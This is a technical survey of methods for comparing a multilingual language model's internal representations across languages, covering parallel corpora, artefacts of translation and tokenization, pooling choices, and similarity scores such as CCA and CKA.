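# Comparing a multilingual model's internal representations across languages: methods and their validity

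## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

A multilingual language model is a neural network that has been trained on documents in many languages and can continue text in any of them. The training data usually have no labels showing which sentences are translations of each other, yet the trained model can often answer the same question in English, French or Chinese. To find out how, researchers give the model parallel sentences (translations of the same sentence in different languages), record the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and compare them. They want to know whether the model has one internal form for a given meaning or a separate form for each language.

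*High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of one form for all languages to machine-translation proposals of the 1950s and 1960s, which called for an "interlingua", a language-neutral code between the source and target languages. Engineers designed those codes by hand, but a language model's internal code develops during training, so researchers have to measure whether it resembles an interlingua.

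A model's answers alone do not show whether it uses the same internal representations across languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) point out in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* that a model may solve the same arithmetic problem in German and in Russian through shared internal features, or through language-specific computations that happen to produce the same number. Differing answers are just as ambiguous. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers two explanations for models whose English and Swahili outputs differ in meaning: the model has distinct representations of social concepts in each language, or it has one representation and the final choice of words depends on the language.

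### From a sentence to vectors

A multilingual model's tokenizer, a fixed program, splits "The cat sleeps" and its French translation, "Le chat dort", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a long list. The English sentence might, for example, become three tokens (The, cat, sleeps) and the French one four (Le, chat, d, ort). An embedding table then assigns each token a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In the five small models that Bogdanov and Huang study, *d* is between 2,048 and 3,072.

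These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and the earlier ones, and adds the update to the vector already there. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write this as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position *i* after layer *j*, and $f_j$ is the computation of layer *j*. That computation typically consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector into one score for every token on the list, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

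Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a vector can carry information that nothing later in the model uses. The stream also has no privileged axes, meaning that if one rotated it and rotated every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate therefore may not mean anything by itself, so researchers usually look for information along directions that combine many coordinates.

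"Hidden state" and "representation" are both names for the vector $h_i^{(j)}$. In a model with 32 layers, such as Meta's Llama 2 7B, the three English tokens give 99 vectors (counting the embeddings) and the four French tokens give 132. In a model like this, the vector at "The" cannot reflect the cat, which comes later, and only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole sentence. To get a single representation of the sentence, the researcher therefore has to choose a layer, and then either choose one token's vector or combine the vectors across tokens.

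### Three claims behind the word "shared"

Suppose a multilingual model's vectors for "The cat sleeps" and "Le chat dort" are similar at some middle layer. Saying that the model "shares" its representation across the two languages can mean at least three things, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

*Geometric correspondence* is the claim that the two languages' vectors have the same arrangement. It may mean that each sentence lies close to its translation or, more weakly, that the distances between sentences match across the two languages. For example, if "The cat sleeps" is near "The dog sleeps" and far from "Taxes rose", the same is true of their French translations. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, describe the weaker form as a statement about shape, which makes sense even for two separate models whose vectors are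 in different spaces. Similarity scores, which measure how alike two sets of representations are, bear on this claim.

*Common read-out* is the claim that a property lies along the same direction in both languages. Researchers usually test it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from representations, such as whether a sentence is about a cat or a dog. They train the probe on English vectors and apply it to French ones without refitting. Doshi and colleagues call this "alignment" and distinguish it from similarity, because a score that ignores rotations cannot detect it. For example, suppose the English vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 0) for dog, and the French vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The distance between cat and dog is the same in both languages, but an English probe that uses only the first coordinate outputs zero for every French sentence, so it cannot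 tell cat from dog. The logit lens is also a form of read-out. It applies the model's output layer to an intermediate representation to see which words score highest.

*Common use* is the claim that the model's later computation depends on the same representation in both languages. Similarity scores, probes and the logit lens are all observations, and Dumas and colleagues stress that none of them is causal, so researchers have to intervene to test common use. The main technique is activation patching, in which they copy an activation from the model's run on a donor prompt into its run on a recipient prompt and measure how the output changes. Finding individual neurons, attention heads or learned features that respond in both languages is also observation, and such work tests common use only if researchers alter those components.

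Researchers outside language modelling also distinguish information that can be read out of a system from information the system uses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. A state can hold relevant information in an easily decodable form and still play no causal role in behaviour. Some philosophers would not call such a state a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a "use criterion" from Harding (2023), by which a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property to perform its task. Machine-learning researchers usually call any hidden state a representation, which is harmless as long as nobody infers from the name that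 the system uses the information.

So "sharing" in a geometric sense concerns where the vectors lie, and in a causal sense it concerns what the model does with them.

### A toy model with correspondence and read-out but no common use

A hypothetical model is given one of four sentences and must name the animal in that sentence's language. At a middle layer, its vector at the last token has four numbers.

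| Sentence | x₁ (animal) | x₂ (animal, English only) | x₃ (animal, French only) | x₄ (language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The dog sleeps | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Le chat dort | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Le chien dort | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The geometry corresponds across the two languages. The cat and dog sentences are √8 apart in both, and the nearest neighbour of "The cat sleeps" is its translation, √6 away. Read-out also carries over from English to French. The difference between the two English vectors gives a probe that adds x₁ and x₂. Its output is 2 and −2 for the English sentences and 1 and −1 for the French ones, so it sorts all four correctly without refitting.

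The model could have either of two output layers. In the *split* version, the score is x₂ for "cat", −x₂ for "dog", x₃ for "chat" and −x₃ for "chien". In the *common* version, the score is x₁ + x₄ for "cat", −x₁ + x₄ for "dog", x₁ − x₄ for "chat" and −x₁ − x₄ for "chien". Both versions produce the right word for all four sentences. Their middle-layer vectors are identical, so any similarity score or trained probe gives the same results for both.

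An intervention distinguishes the two versions. If we run each on "Le chat dort" and overwrite x₁ with its value from "The dog sleeps", which is −1, the common version's output changes to "chien", so a number from an English sentence has determined a French word. The split version still outputs "chat", because nothing in it depends on x₁. Although x₁ is the same in both languages, the split version uses x₂ in English and x₃ in French. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes the general point that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it when it generates text.

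A low similarity score does not rule out common use, just as a high one does not establish it. If the language number is ten times as large, so that x₄ is 10 in English and −10 in French, the common version works exactly as before, and the same intervention still turns "chat" into "chien". But the cosine similarity of "The cat sleeps" and "Le chat dort" (1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones) drops from 0 to −0.97. Anyone who compared the two vectors directly would wrongly conclude that the languages have almost nothing in common.

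### The rival hypotheses

The boldest hypothesis is a shared representation independent of language. In the precise form given by Dumas and colleagues, the vector for a concept *C* in language *ℓ* is a sum, $z_C + z_\ell$, whose two parts lie in orthogonal subspaces. One can then change either the concept or the language without changing the other. "Cat" and "chat" would have the same $z_C$ and differ only in $z_\ell$.

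Under *separate representations per language*, no such decomposition exists. French has its own vector for the concept of a cat, and changing the language means changing the concept vector too. Dumas and colleagues point out that, for translation, a model with entangled concepts needs a separate mechanism for each pair of input and output languages to turn a concept into a word, whereas a model with language-independent concepts needs only one per output language. For ten languages, that is 90 mechanisms rather than 10. This difference is a reason to expect shared concepts, but training is not guaranteed to find the solution with the fewest mechanisms.

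*Routing through English* is the hypothesis that the model passes through an English-like intermediate state even when the prompt and answer are both in French. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, describe the general version, in which some "latent language" serves as the internal pivot. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses "pivot" more broadly, to mean a shared representation that need not be English.

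In *partial sharing*, languages share some of their representations but not all. Wilie and colleagues propose that the representation space has a core region, where languages overlap in meaning, and fragmented regions for languages that the model fits into the core less well, perhaps because they had little training text or differ a lot in structure from the others. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes multilingual representations as "neither fully independent nor fully entangled".

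These hypotheses are less mutually exclusive than their names suggest. Routing through English is a kind of sharing, because English and French prompts would produce the same internal state, but that state would be English-like rather than language-neutral. Partial sharing is the easiest hypothesis to defend because it fits many possible results, which also makes it the least informative until someone specifies which languages, layers and content are shared. For example, French and English might share a representation of "cat" only in the middle layers, while a language with little training text might not share it in any layer.

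### What depends on the answer

Bogdanov and Huang write that one interpretability analysis can cover all languages if representations are shared, but each language needs its own analysis if computations are language-specific. This difference matters because current research concentrates on English. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, as largely English-dominant. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, reports that even non-English languages with plenty of data receive minimal attention.

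Safety monitoring is one example. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) takes the average representation of harmful English prompts at a given layer and subtracts the average for safe English prompts. The paper associates the resulting direction with refusal, and the question is whether harmful prompts in another language shift the representation the same way. An alarm triggered by representations that lie far along this direction needs only common read-out to work in the second language, whereas strengthening refusal by editing the representation needs common use. In the split version of the toy model, the English probe would work well as a French monitor, but editing x₁ would change no answer in either language.

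### Artefacts of method

An artefact of method is a result that would appear even if the model lacked the property the researcher infers from it. The toy model can produce one. Appending a fifth number, 20, to all four vectors (with x₄ back at 1 and −1) gives a cosine similarity of 0.99 both for "The cat sleeps" and "Le chat dort", which are translations, and for "The cat sleeps" and "Le chien dort", which are not. The first score alone would look like excellent evidence of shared meaning, but the constant accounts for nearly all of it and carries no information about animals. Vectors in real models also tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, warn that it makes any two vectors look close by default. The remedy in the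 toy case is to score sentence pairs that are not translations and see whether the similarity drops.

Each family of methods can mislead in its own way. A probe trained on English vectors to tell sentences about cats from sentences about dogs may learn to detect length instead, if the cat sentences are shorter. If their French translations are shorter too, the probe can succeed in French without detecting any concept of a cat. Bayazit and colleagues ask which part of a latent-language estimate reflects the model's computation and which part reflects the assumptions of the diagnostic.

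Interventions can also mislead. In the split version, copying x₁ from "The cat sleeps" into the run on "Le chat dort" does not change the answer. A test of functional interchangeability, meaning whether an activation from one language can stand in for its counterpart in another, could count that as a success. But copying x₁ from "The dog sleeps" does not change the answer either, so the first result is not evidence that the activations are interchangeable.

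## Choosing parallel texts and extracting comparable vectors

Some artefacts enter a comparison before anyone computes a score, through the sentences a researcher picks and the vectors that stand for them.

### Where parallel text comes from

A common source of parallel text is FLORES-200, or its maintained successor FLORES+. For an earlier edition, professional translators translated 3,001 English sentences from Wikimedia's news, children's and travel sites into 101 languages, according to Taguchi, Mai and colleagues in *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025). The collection now covers more than 200 languages. Researchers usually use a public portion called devtest. The other resources in the table suit narrower purposes.

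| Resource | Contents | Good for | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, FLORES+ | 1,012 devtest sentences in over 200 languages | Comparing sentences across many languages | English originals, uneven translations |
| NTREX-128 | News text in 128 languages | Repeating a FLORES result on other sentences | Names and numbers that match on the surface |
| Belebele | Reading-comprehension questions | Relating representations to right and wrong answers | Its passages come from FLORES |
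| BabelNet word lists | Words in many languages, grouped by concept | Swapping one concept for another | Ambiguous words and cognates |
| MGSM | School maths problems translated from English | Comparing reasoning that has a checkable answer | Digits that match across languages |

Belebele has about 900 items in each of 122 language variants, according to *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026). Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, use it alongside FLORES+ and note that the two share material. A result that appears in both therefore holds for two tasks but only one body of text. Holmström and colleagues' comparison of similarity on FLORES with performance on five tasks has the same overlap, because two of the tasks, Belebele and the topic-classification set SIB-200, reuse FLORES sentences.

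Word lists avoid the complications of whole sentences, but a word may have no exact counterpart in another language. English "bark" can mean the covering of a tree or the sound a dog makes, while French uses "écorce" for the first and "aboiement" for the second. For *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) instead wrote separate sentences in five languages around 72 target words. Their English example for "animal" is about the species in a zoo, and their French one is about a lion on the savannah. This avoids translation, but the sentences match only in topic, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly.

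### How translation changes the comparison

*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) notes that translators made FLORES+ directly from English. An English–French comparison therefore pairs original English with translated French, while a French–Swahili comparison pairs two translations of the same English text.

Translated text keeps traces of its source language, known as translationese. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a classifier separated translated from original text with high accuracy, and other work that still found traces after a human had edited a machine translation. French that follows the structure of an English sentence may give vectors closer to the English ones than ordinary French would. This matters most for the hypothesis that the model routes other languages through English,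 because an English-like state in the middle layers could partly reflect English-like input. Researchers can check for this effect by repeating the measurement on text originally written in French and then translated into English.

Translation also restricts the subject matter. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models' scores on a translated version of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam, with their scores on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The model rankings agreed closely when the native test covered a similar school curriculum (a rank correlation of 0.89) and much less when it covered facts about Sweden (0.51). After controlling for model size and general proficiency in the language, the translated score added no significant information about performance on the Swedish facts. The Swedish test was also the only one with open-ended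 answers, which may partly explain the weaker agreement. Although the study measured test scores, the same caution applies to representations. High similarity on translated encyclopedia sentences is evidence about content that English speakers also write about, and may not extend to local knowledge.

### Errors, surface matches and memorised sentences

Texts labelled parallel sometimes differ in meaning. Taguchi and colleagues asked one native speaker of each of four languages to judge 50 FLORES+ translations. The annotators accepted 34 of the Japanese sentences, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Some of these judgements may reflect one person's taste, but the Jinghpaw annotator also marked 13 sentences as having critical errors, meaning that the translation was unfit for use. One English sentence says that at 11:20 the police asked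 protesters to move back onto the pavement, because they had to balance the right to protest against the traffic. Translated back into English, the Jinghpaw version says that "they" told people to move sideways and to organise the houses that blocked the way.

If a model's vectors for a sentence and a bad translation of it are far apart, the model may have represented both correctly. This makes it harder to test the hypothesis of partial sharing, which predicts low similarity for languages with little training text. Good translators may be scarce for the same languages, so bad translations alone can produce the predicted pattern.

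*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates major errors, which change the meaning or can mislead, from minor ones, which largely preserve it. Even minor errors can matter when comparing vectors. The South Azerbaijani annotator objected mostly to spelling, particularly missing zero-width non-joiners, which are invisible characters that stop certain letters from joining. Most readers still understand a word that is missing one, but the tokenizer may split it differently.

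Other faults in the parallel texts raise similarity scores. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) reports user complaints that the versions in several Arabic dialects are nearly identical to Standard Arabic and that the Cantonese version is really Mandarin in traditional characters. We learn little about the model from a high score between such versions, because the input is almost the same text.

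Correct translations also share surface material. The Jinghpaw and English sentences about the protest both contain "11:20", so a search for the most similar English sentence might find the right one from the time alone, even though the Jinghpaw is a mistranslation. Taguchi and colleagues built fake translations using only filler and names copied from the English sentence, and these scored above zero on standard translation measures in every Latin-script language they tried. Cognates and identically spelled words cause similar trouble. Schut and colleagues looked for English words in the intermediate layers of models writing in other languages. For a word like "water", which is the same in English and Dutch, they could not tell which language the model was favouring. Researchers can remove sentences that share names, digits or spellings and see how far the score drops. They can also compare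 languages with different scripts, although digits often stay the same.

The benchmark may also be in the model's training data. The documented fine-tuning data of BLOOMZ-7B1, a multilingual model, includes FLORES-200. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found that the model translated moderately well even for language pairs it had not been trained on, mainly because it had memorised the sentences in the output language. If a model has learned particular sentences as translations of one another, their representations may be similar in a way that does not extend to new sentences.

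Using FLORES sentences, Holmström and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised one sharing score of the small model BLOOM-560M from 0.21 to 0.84, and another from 0.25 to 0.37. The tuned model belongs to the BLOOMZ family, so exposure to the test sentences could account for part of the rise. The largest BLOOMZ model's scores changed only modestly, which is some evidence against that explanation, since *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that contamination inflates larger models' translation scores more. But the large model's first score was already 0.79 before tuning, so it had less room to rise.

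When the training data are open, researchers can search them for the parallel sentences. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) searched the training text of 208 languages for the first ten tokens of every FLORES sentence. It found no matches for 72% of the languages, but it found 7,155 for Samoan and dropped that language from the analysis. When a model's training data are undisclosed, it is safer to add parallel sentences written after training ended.

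### Which layer and which token

Similarity varies with depth, and the layer where it peaks differs between models. One of the scores that Holmström and colleagues compute peaks at layer 8 of 28 in Qwen3-0.6B and at layer 16 of 30 in BLOOM-7.1B, so layer 10 is past the peak in the first model and before it in the second. Reporting only the best layer can favour models with more layers, because each extra layer is another chance for a high score. Holmström and colleagues found that their ranking of methods was the same whether they summarised each score by its peak or by its mean over layers.

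Which token's vector can represent a sentence depends on the model's architecture. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can draw on the whole sentence, and researchers often use the vector of a special marker at the start as a summary. This does not work in a decoder, where each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If every input begins with the same start marker, the marker's vector is the same for every sentence in every language, so the cosine similarity is 1 whether or not the sentences are translations.

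The last token of a decoder attends to the whole sentence, but its vector also reflects the token itself and the model's prediction of what comes next. Both depend on how the sentence ends. "I saw the cat yesterday" ends with the time, while its German translation, "Ich habe gestern die Katze gesehen", ends with the verb. In the earlier example, "The cat sleeps" ended on a whole word and "Le chat dort" on the fragment "ort". Adding a full stop makes the endings more alike, but Chinese and Hindi use different marks from English, and the model will predict a different continuation after a complete sentence with a full stop than after an unfinished phrase.

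A fixed ending solves much of this. Qian and Scherrer end every reading question with "Answer:" and every translation prompt with the name of the output language and a colon. They take the vector at that last position, which makes it meaningful to copy a vector from one prompt to another. However, the vector now reflects the task as well as the sentence. In the translation prompts it comes right after the name of the output language, so it would be a poor choice for testing whether the model represents the sentence independently of language.

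### Pooling

Pooling avoids reliance on one position. For a sentence of $T$ tokens with vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_T$ at some layer, the plain mean and the position-weighted mean are

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i, \qquad \tilde h = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{2i}{T(T+1)}\, h_i .$$

The second gives later tokens more weight because, in a decoder, they have seen more of the sentence. For the four tokens of "Le chat dort", the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Word-aligned pooling works on a smaller scale. It pairs each word with its translation and averages only the tokens inside that word:

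$$z_w = \frac{1}{|T(w)|}\sum_{t \in T(w)} h_t ,$$

where $T(w)$ is the set of tokens that make up word $w$.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tried all three on separate monolingual models. Their similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the pattern of similarities among sentences or words matches between two sets of vectors. They also computed it on shuffled pairs, which are not translations. On FLORES, averaged over 36 language pairs at the last layer, they got these values:

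| Pooling | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Word-aligned | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Changing the corpus had much less effect, with the score for mean-pooled translations staying between 0.68 and 0.72 across four collections of parallel text. Pooling alone could account for the difference between a 0.78 in one study and a 0.38 in another, so such a gap doesn't show that one model shares far more across languages than the other. The low word-level score is not necessarily more accurate, since it measures only the similarity of single words and depends on the program that pairs them. Zhou and colleagues used SimAlign, which pairs words by the similarity of their vectors in another model, so it may favour words that are easy to match.

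Holmström and colleagues found a starker case in BLOOM-7.1B, where the fraction of vectors that fit another language's cluster better than their own peaked at 0.79 for token vectors but was zero at every layer for sentence means. Another of their scores, based on nearest neighbours, ranked the models almost identically with both kinds of vector, but it was more sensitive to anisotropy with sentence means. Subtracting the average vector of all languages moved this score's peak by up to 0.127 for sentence means and at most 0.010 for tokens. This is probably because averaging cancels much of what differs between tokens and keeps what they share, including any constant offset. Pooling was also part of a dispute over whether mBERT, an early multilingual encoder, represents its languages in a common space.

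### Words that split into several tokens

Tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, differs between languages, which can make the same representation look different. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "newspaper" whole but splits its Finnish translation, "sanomalehti", into four pieces, and the model represents a completed word meaning "newspaper" by (1, 0) and any unfinished fragment by (0, 1). The English word then gives one vector, (1, 0), while the Finnish word gives (0, 1) for each of its first three pieces and (1, 0) for its last.

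At that last piece, the Finnish and English vectors have a cosine similarity of 1. But the average of the four Finnish vectors is (0.25, 0.75), and its cosine similarity with the English vector is only 0.32. Averaging therefore hides the fact that the model represents "newspaper" identically in both languages.

The split also changes the word's weight in a sentence. If the sentence has four other words of one token each, "newspaper" contributes one fifth of the English mean, while "sanomalehti" contributes half of the Finnish one. In measures that pool tokens from all languages, the Finnish text can dominate because it has more tokens. If every Finnish word had four tokens and every English word had one, about 80% of each token's nearest neighbours would be Finnish even if the vectors were perfectly mixed.

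Drawing an equal number of tokens from each language corrects this last imbalance. Holmström and colleagues sampled 10,000 per language, and the score based on language clusters stayed close to its results on the full, unequal sets. However, the sampled tokens still aren't equivalent across languages. In the extreme Finnish case, 10,000 tokens would contain only 2,500 complete words, so three quarters of the vectors would come from tokens that appear before the end of a word.

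Word-aligned spans give each word equal weight, but averaging over a span can still include unfinished fragments, as it did for "sanomalehti". In a decoder, using only the word's last token avoids this. Schut and colleagues list unequal token counts as a limitation of their comparison. The measured strength of circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) can also depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

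The remaining remedy is to include the token count as a covariate, an extra variable in the regression. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, did this to find out why multilingual models handle ambiguous words worse than monolingual ones. They used 672 English and 812 Spanish sentence pairs, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", with human ratings of how related the two uses of the ambiguous word are. For each of 24 encoder models, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors and calculated R², the share of the variation in human ratings that this distance explained. Multilingual models had an R² about 0.16 lower than monolingual models, after controlling for size, layer and language.

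Trott and Rivière then measured three possible reasons. In both languages, the multilingual models split words into more tokens and had lower isotropy. Their maximum attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning (here "marinated" or "friendly") was lower only in Spanish. Once the regression included all three factors, adding whether a model was multilingual no longer improved the fit.

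The evidence doesn't establish that token splitting causes the penalty. More tokens went with worse performance, but so did more attention to the disambiguating word, the opposite of what Trott and Rivière expected. Only four of the models were multilingual, and the analysis was correlational. Trott and Rivière acknowledge that differences in tokenization might produce the differences in isotropy or attention, or that an unmeasured factor might be responsible. Adjusting for token count may also remove part of a real difference in how well the model represents languages, if those with many tokens per word are also those with little training text.

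### Keeping only the items a model solves

Researchers often keep only the problems a model solves in every language, since it is hard to study a computation that fails. But the model may succeed in every language partly because it uses a shared computation. If so, the filter favors problems that show the sharing researchers are trying to detect.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 maths problems in English and Swahili. It uses shared features for 300 of them, and solves 90% of those in both languages and the rest in neither. It uses separate features for the other 700, solving 80% in English and 20% in Swahili, and success in one language is independent of success in the other. Keeping only the problems solved in both languages leaves 270 that use shared features and 112 that use separate ones. Shared features are therefore used for 71% of the 382 remaining problems, compared with 30% of the original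 1,000.

Testing only questions that a model gets wrong can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Qian and Scherrer keep Belebele questions that the model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another, then try to repair the wrong answers by activation patching. Because this selection removes the successes, accuracy in the failing language starts at 0.10, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. A patch that merely turned the answers into guesses would therefore look like an improvement. To control for this, they also copy activations from unrelated questions, which raises accuracy to 0.26. A patch has to beat that figure to count as evidence that content has carried over.

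The simplest way to check any filter is to run the analysis on the unfiltered items too and see whether the conclusion changes with the success rate. This may be impractical for activation patching, but similarity scores and probes can be used even when the model answers incorrectly.

### What a study should report

- The corpus, its version and portion, the language in which each text was first written, and any overlap with other datasets in the study.
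- Who checked the translations in each language, and the results on a checked subset or a second corpus.
- How often parallel sentences share names, digits or spellings, and the score without those sentences.
- Whether the model's training or fine-tuning data included the corpus, or that this is unknown.
- The score at every layer, and the rule for choosing a layer if the conclusion rests on one.
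- The exact prompt and final punctuation, the token position, the pooling formula, and the result under at least one other reasonable choice.
- The average number of tokens per word in each language, and how the analysis dealt with the differences.
- The number of items before and after each filter, by language, with unfiltered results where possible.

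## Measuring similarity between two languages' representations

After researchers choose sentences, a layer and a pooling method, they have two tables of numbers to compare, such as $X$ for English and $Y$ for French. Each table has one row for each of $n$ sentences and one column for each of the $d$ coordinates of the representation. Row $i$ of $Y$ represents the translation of the sentence in row $i$ of $X$. A similarity score reduces the two tables to a single number. The common scores differ mainly in which changes to the tables leave that number the same, and a reader who doesn't know which changes those are can easily misread a score.

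### Scores that compare sentence by sentence

The simplest score is the average cosine similarity of matched pairs,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(x_i, y_i), \qquad \cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two vectors for sentence $i$. It runs from −1 to 1. Lengthening or shortening a vector makes no difference, and neither does rotating both languages together. Rotating only the French vectors does change the score, as does adding the same constant to every vector.

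In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the researcher finds the French sentence with the highest cosine similarity to each English sentence and counts how often it is the translation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \arg\max_j \cos(x_i, y_j) = i\,\}.$$

The result runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives $1/n$, so an accuracy of 0.5 is a much stronger result with 10,000 candidates than with ten. Searching from French to English can give a different value. Retrieval uses the same cosines as the first score but depends only on their ranking, so a constant shared by all vectors often has little effect on it. In the first section's toy model with the added constant, the cosine with "The cat sleeps" is still slightly higher for "Le chat dort" (0.993) than for "Le chien dort" (0.988), so retrieval picks the correct translation.

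### Scores that compare whole tables

The first step in computing the remaining scores is to centre each language's table, which means subtracting from each column its average over the sentences. This removes anything that is constant within a language. For example, the toy model's language number becomes zero for every sentence, however large it was.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) is a statistical method that Hotelling introduced in 1936. It finds a weighted sum of the English columns and a weighted sum of the French columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the sentences. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on:

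$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\; Yv_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i .$$

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the mean of these correlations and the mean of their squares as the standard summaries. Both run from 0 to 1. Rotating, stretching or shearing either table changes neither summary, as long as no information is lost, because the weights adjust to compensate.

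This freedom is a problem when there are few sentences. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a score allowing it cannot distinguish between representations when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. On the 1,012 sentences of the FLORES devtest set, CCA would therefore give a score of 1 for practically any model with 2,048 coordinates, even with the translations shuffled.

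*Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SVCCA*, reduces this problem by first discarding the directions along which the vectors vary least. The researcher keeps the $k$ directions that account for, say, 99% of the variance in each table, runs CCA on those, and takes the mean:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i .$$

It also runs from 0 to 1, and it has the same freedom as CCA only if the change to the table leaves the same directions in place after the cut. (If the two tables keep different numbers of directions, $k$ is the smaller.)

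*Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but weights them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that a plain mean underestimates similarity, because many directions in a network are noise that it does not need for its task. They give more weight to a correlation if its weighted sum accounts for more of the original table:

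$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\langle h_i, c_j\rangle| ,$$

where $h_i$ is $Xw_i$ scaled to length one and $c_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The range is again 0 to 1. Since the weights come from only one of the tables, comparing English with French can give a different value from comparing French with English. The literature is inconsistent about what PWCCA ignores. Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, describe it as unaffected by any affine change (a linear change plus a shift), while Kornblith and colleagues list it as sensitive even to rotation. The correlations $\rho_i$ do stay the same under such changes, but the weights depend on the columns of $X$, so the weighted mean can move.

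*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares every English column with every French column:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced it for neural networks, show that the numerator can also be computed from the sentences. One takes the dot product of every English sentence with every other, does the same in French, multiplies the two $n \times n$ tables entry by entry, and adds up the results. CKA is therefore high when sentences that are close together in English are also close together in French, and it stays the same if one rotates either language or multiplies a whole table by a constant. Stretching a single direction does change it. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes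 CKA and its variants as among the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

CKA can also be written in terms of each table's principal directions, the uncorrelated directions along which its vectors vary:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}} .$$

Here $u_i^X$ lists the sentences' positions along English direction $i$, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_i^X$ is proportional to the variance along that direction. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 gives the mean squared canonical correlation, so CCA counts all directions equally, while CKA is dominated by those with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting because, they argue, networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree on their highest-variance directions.

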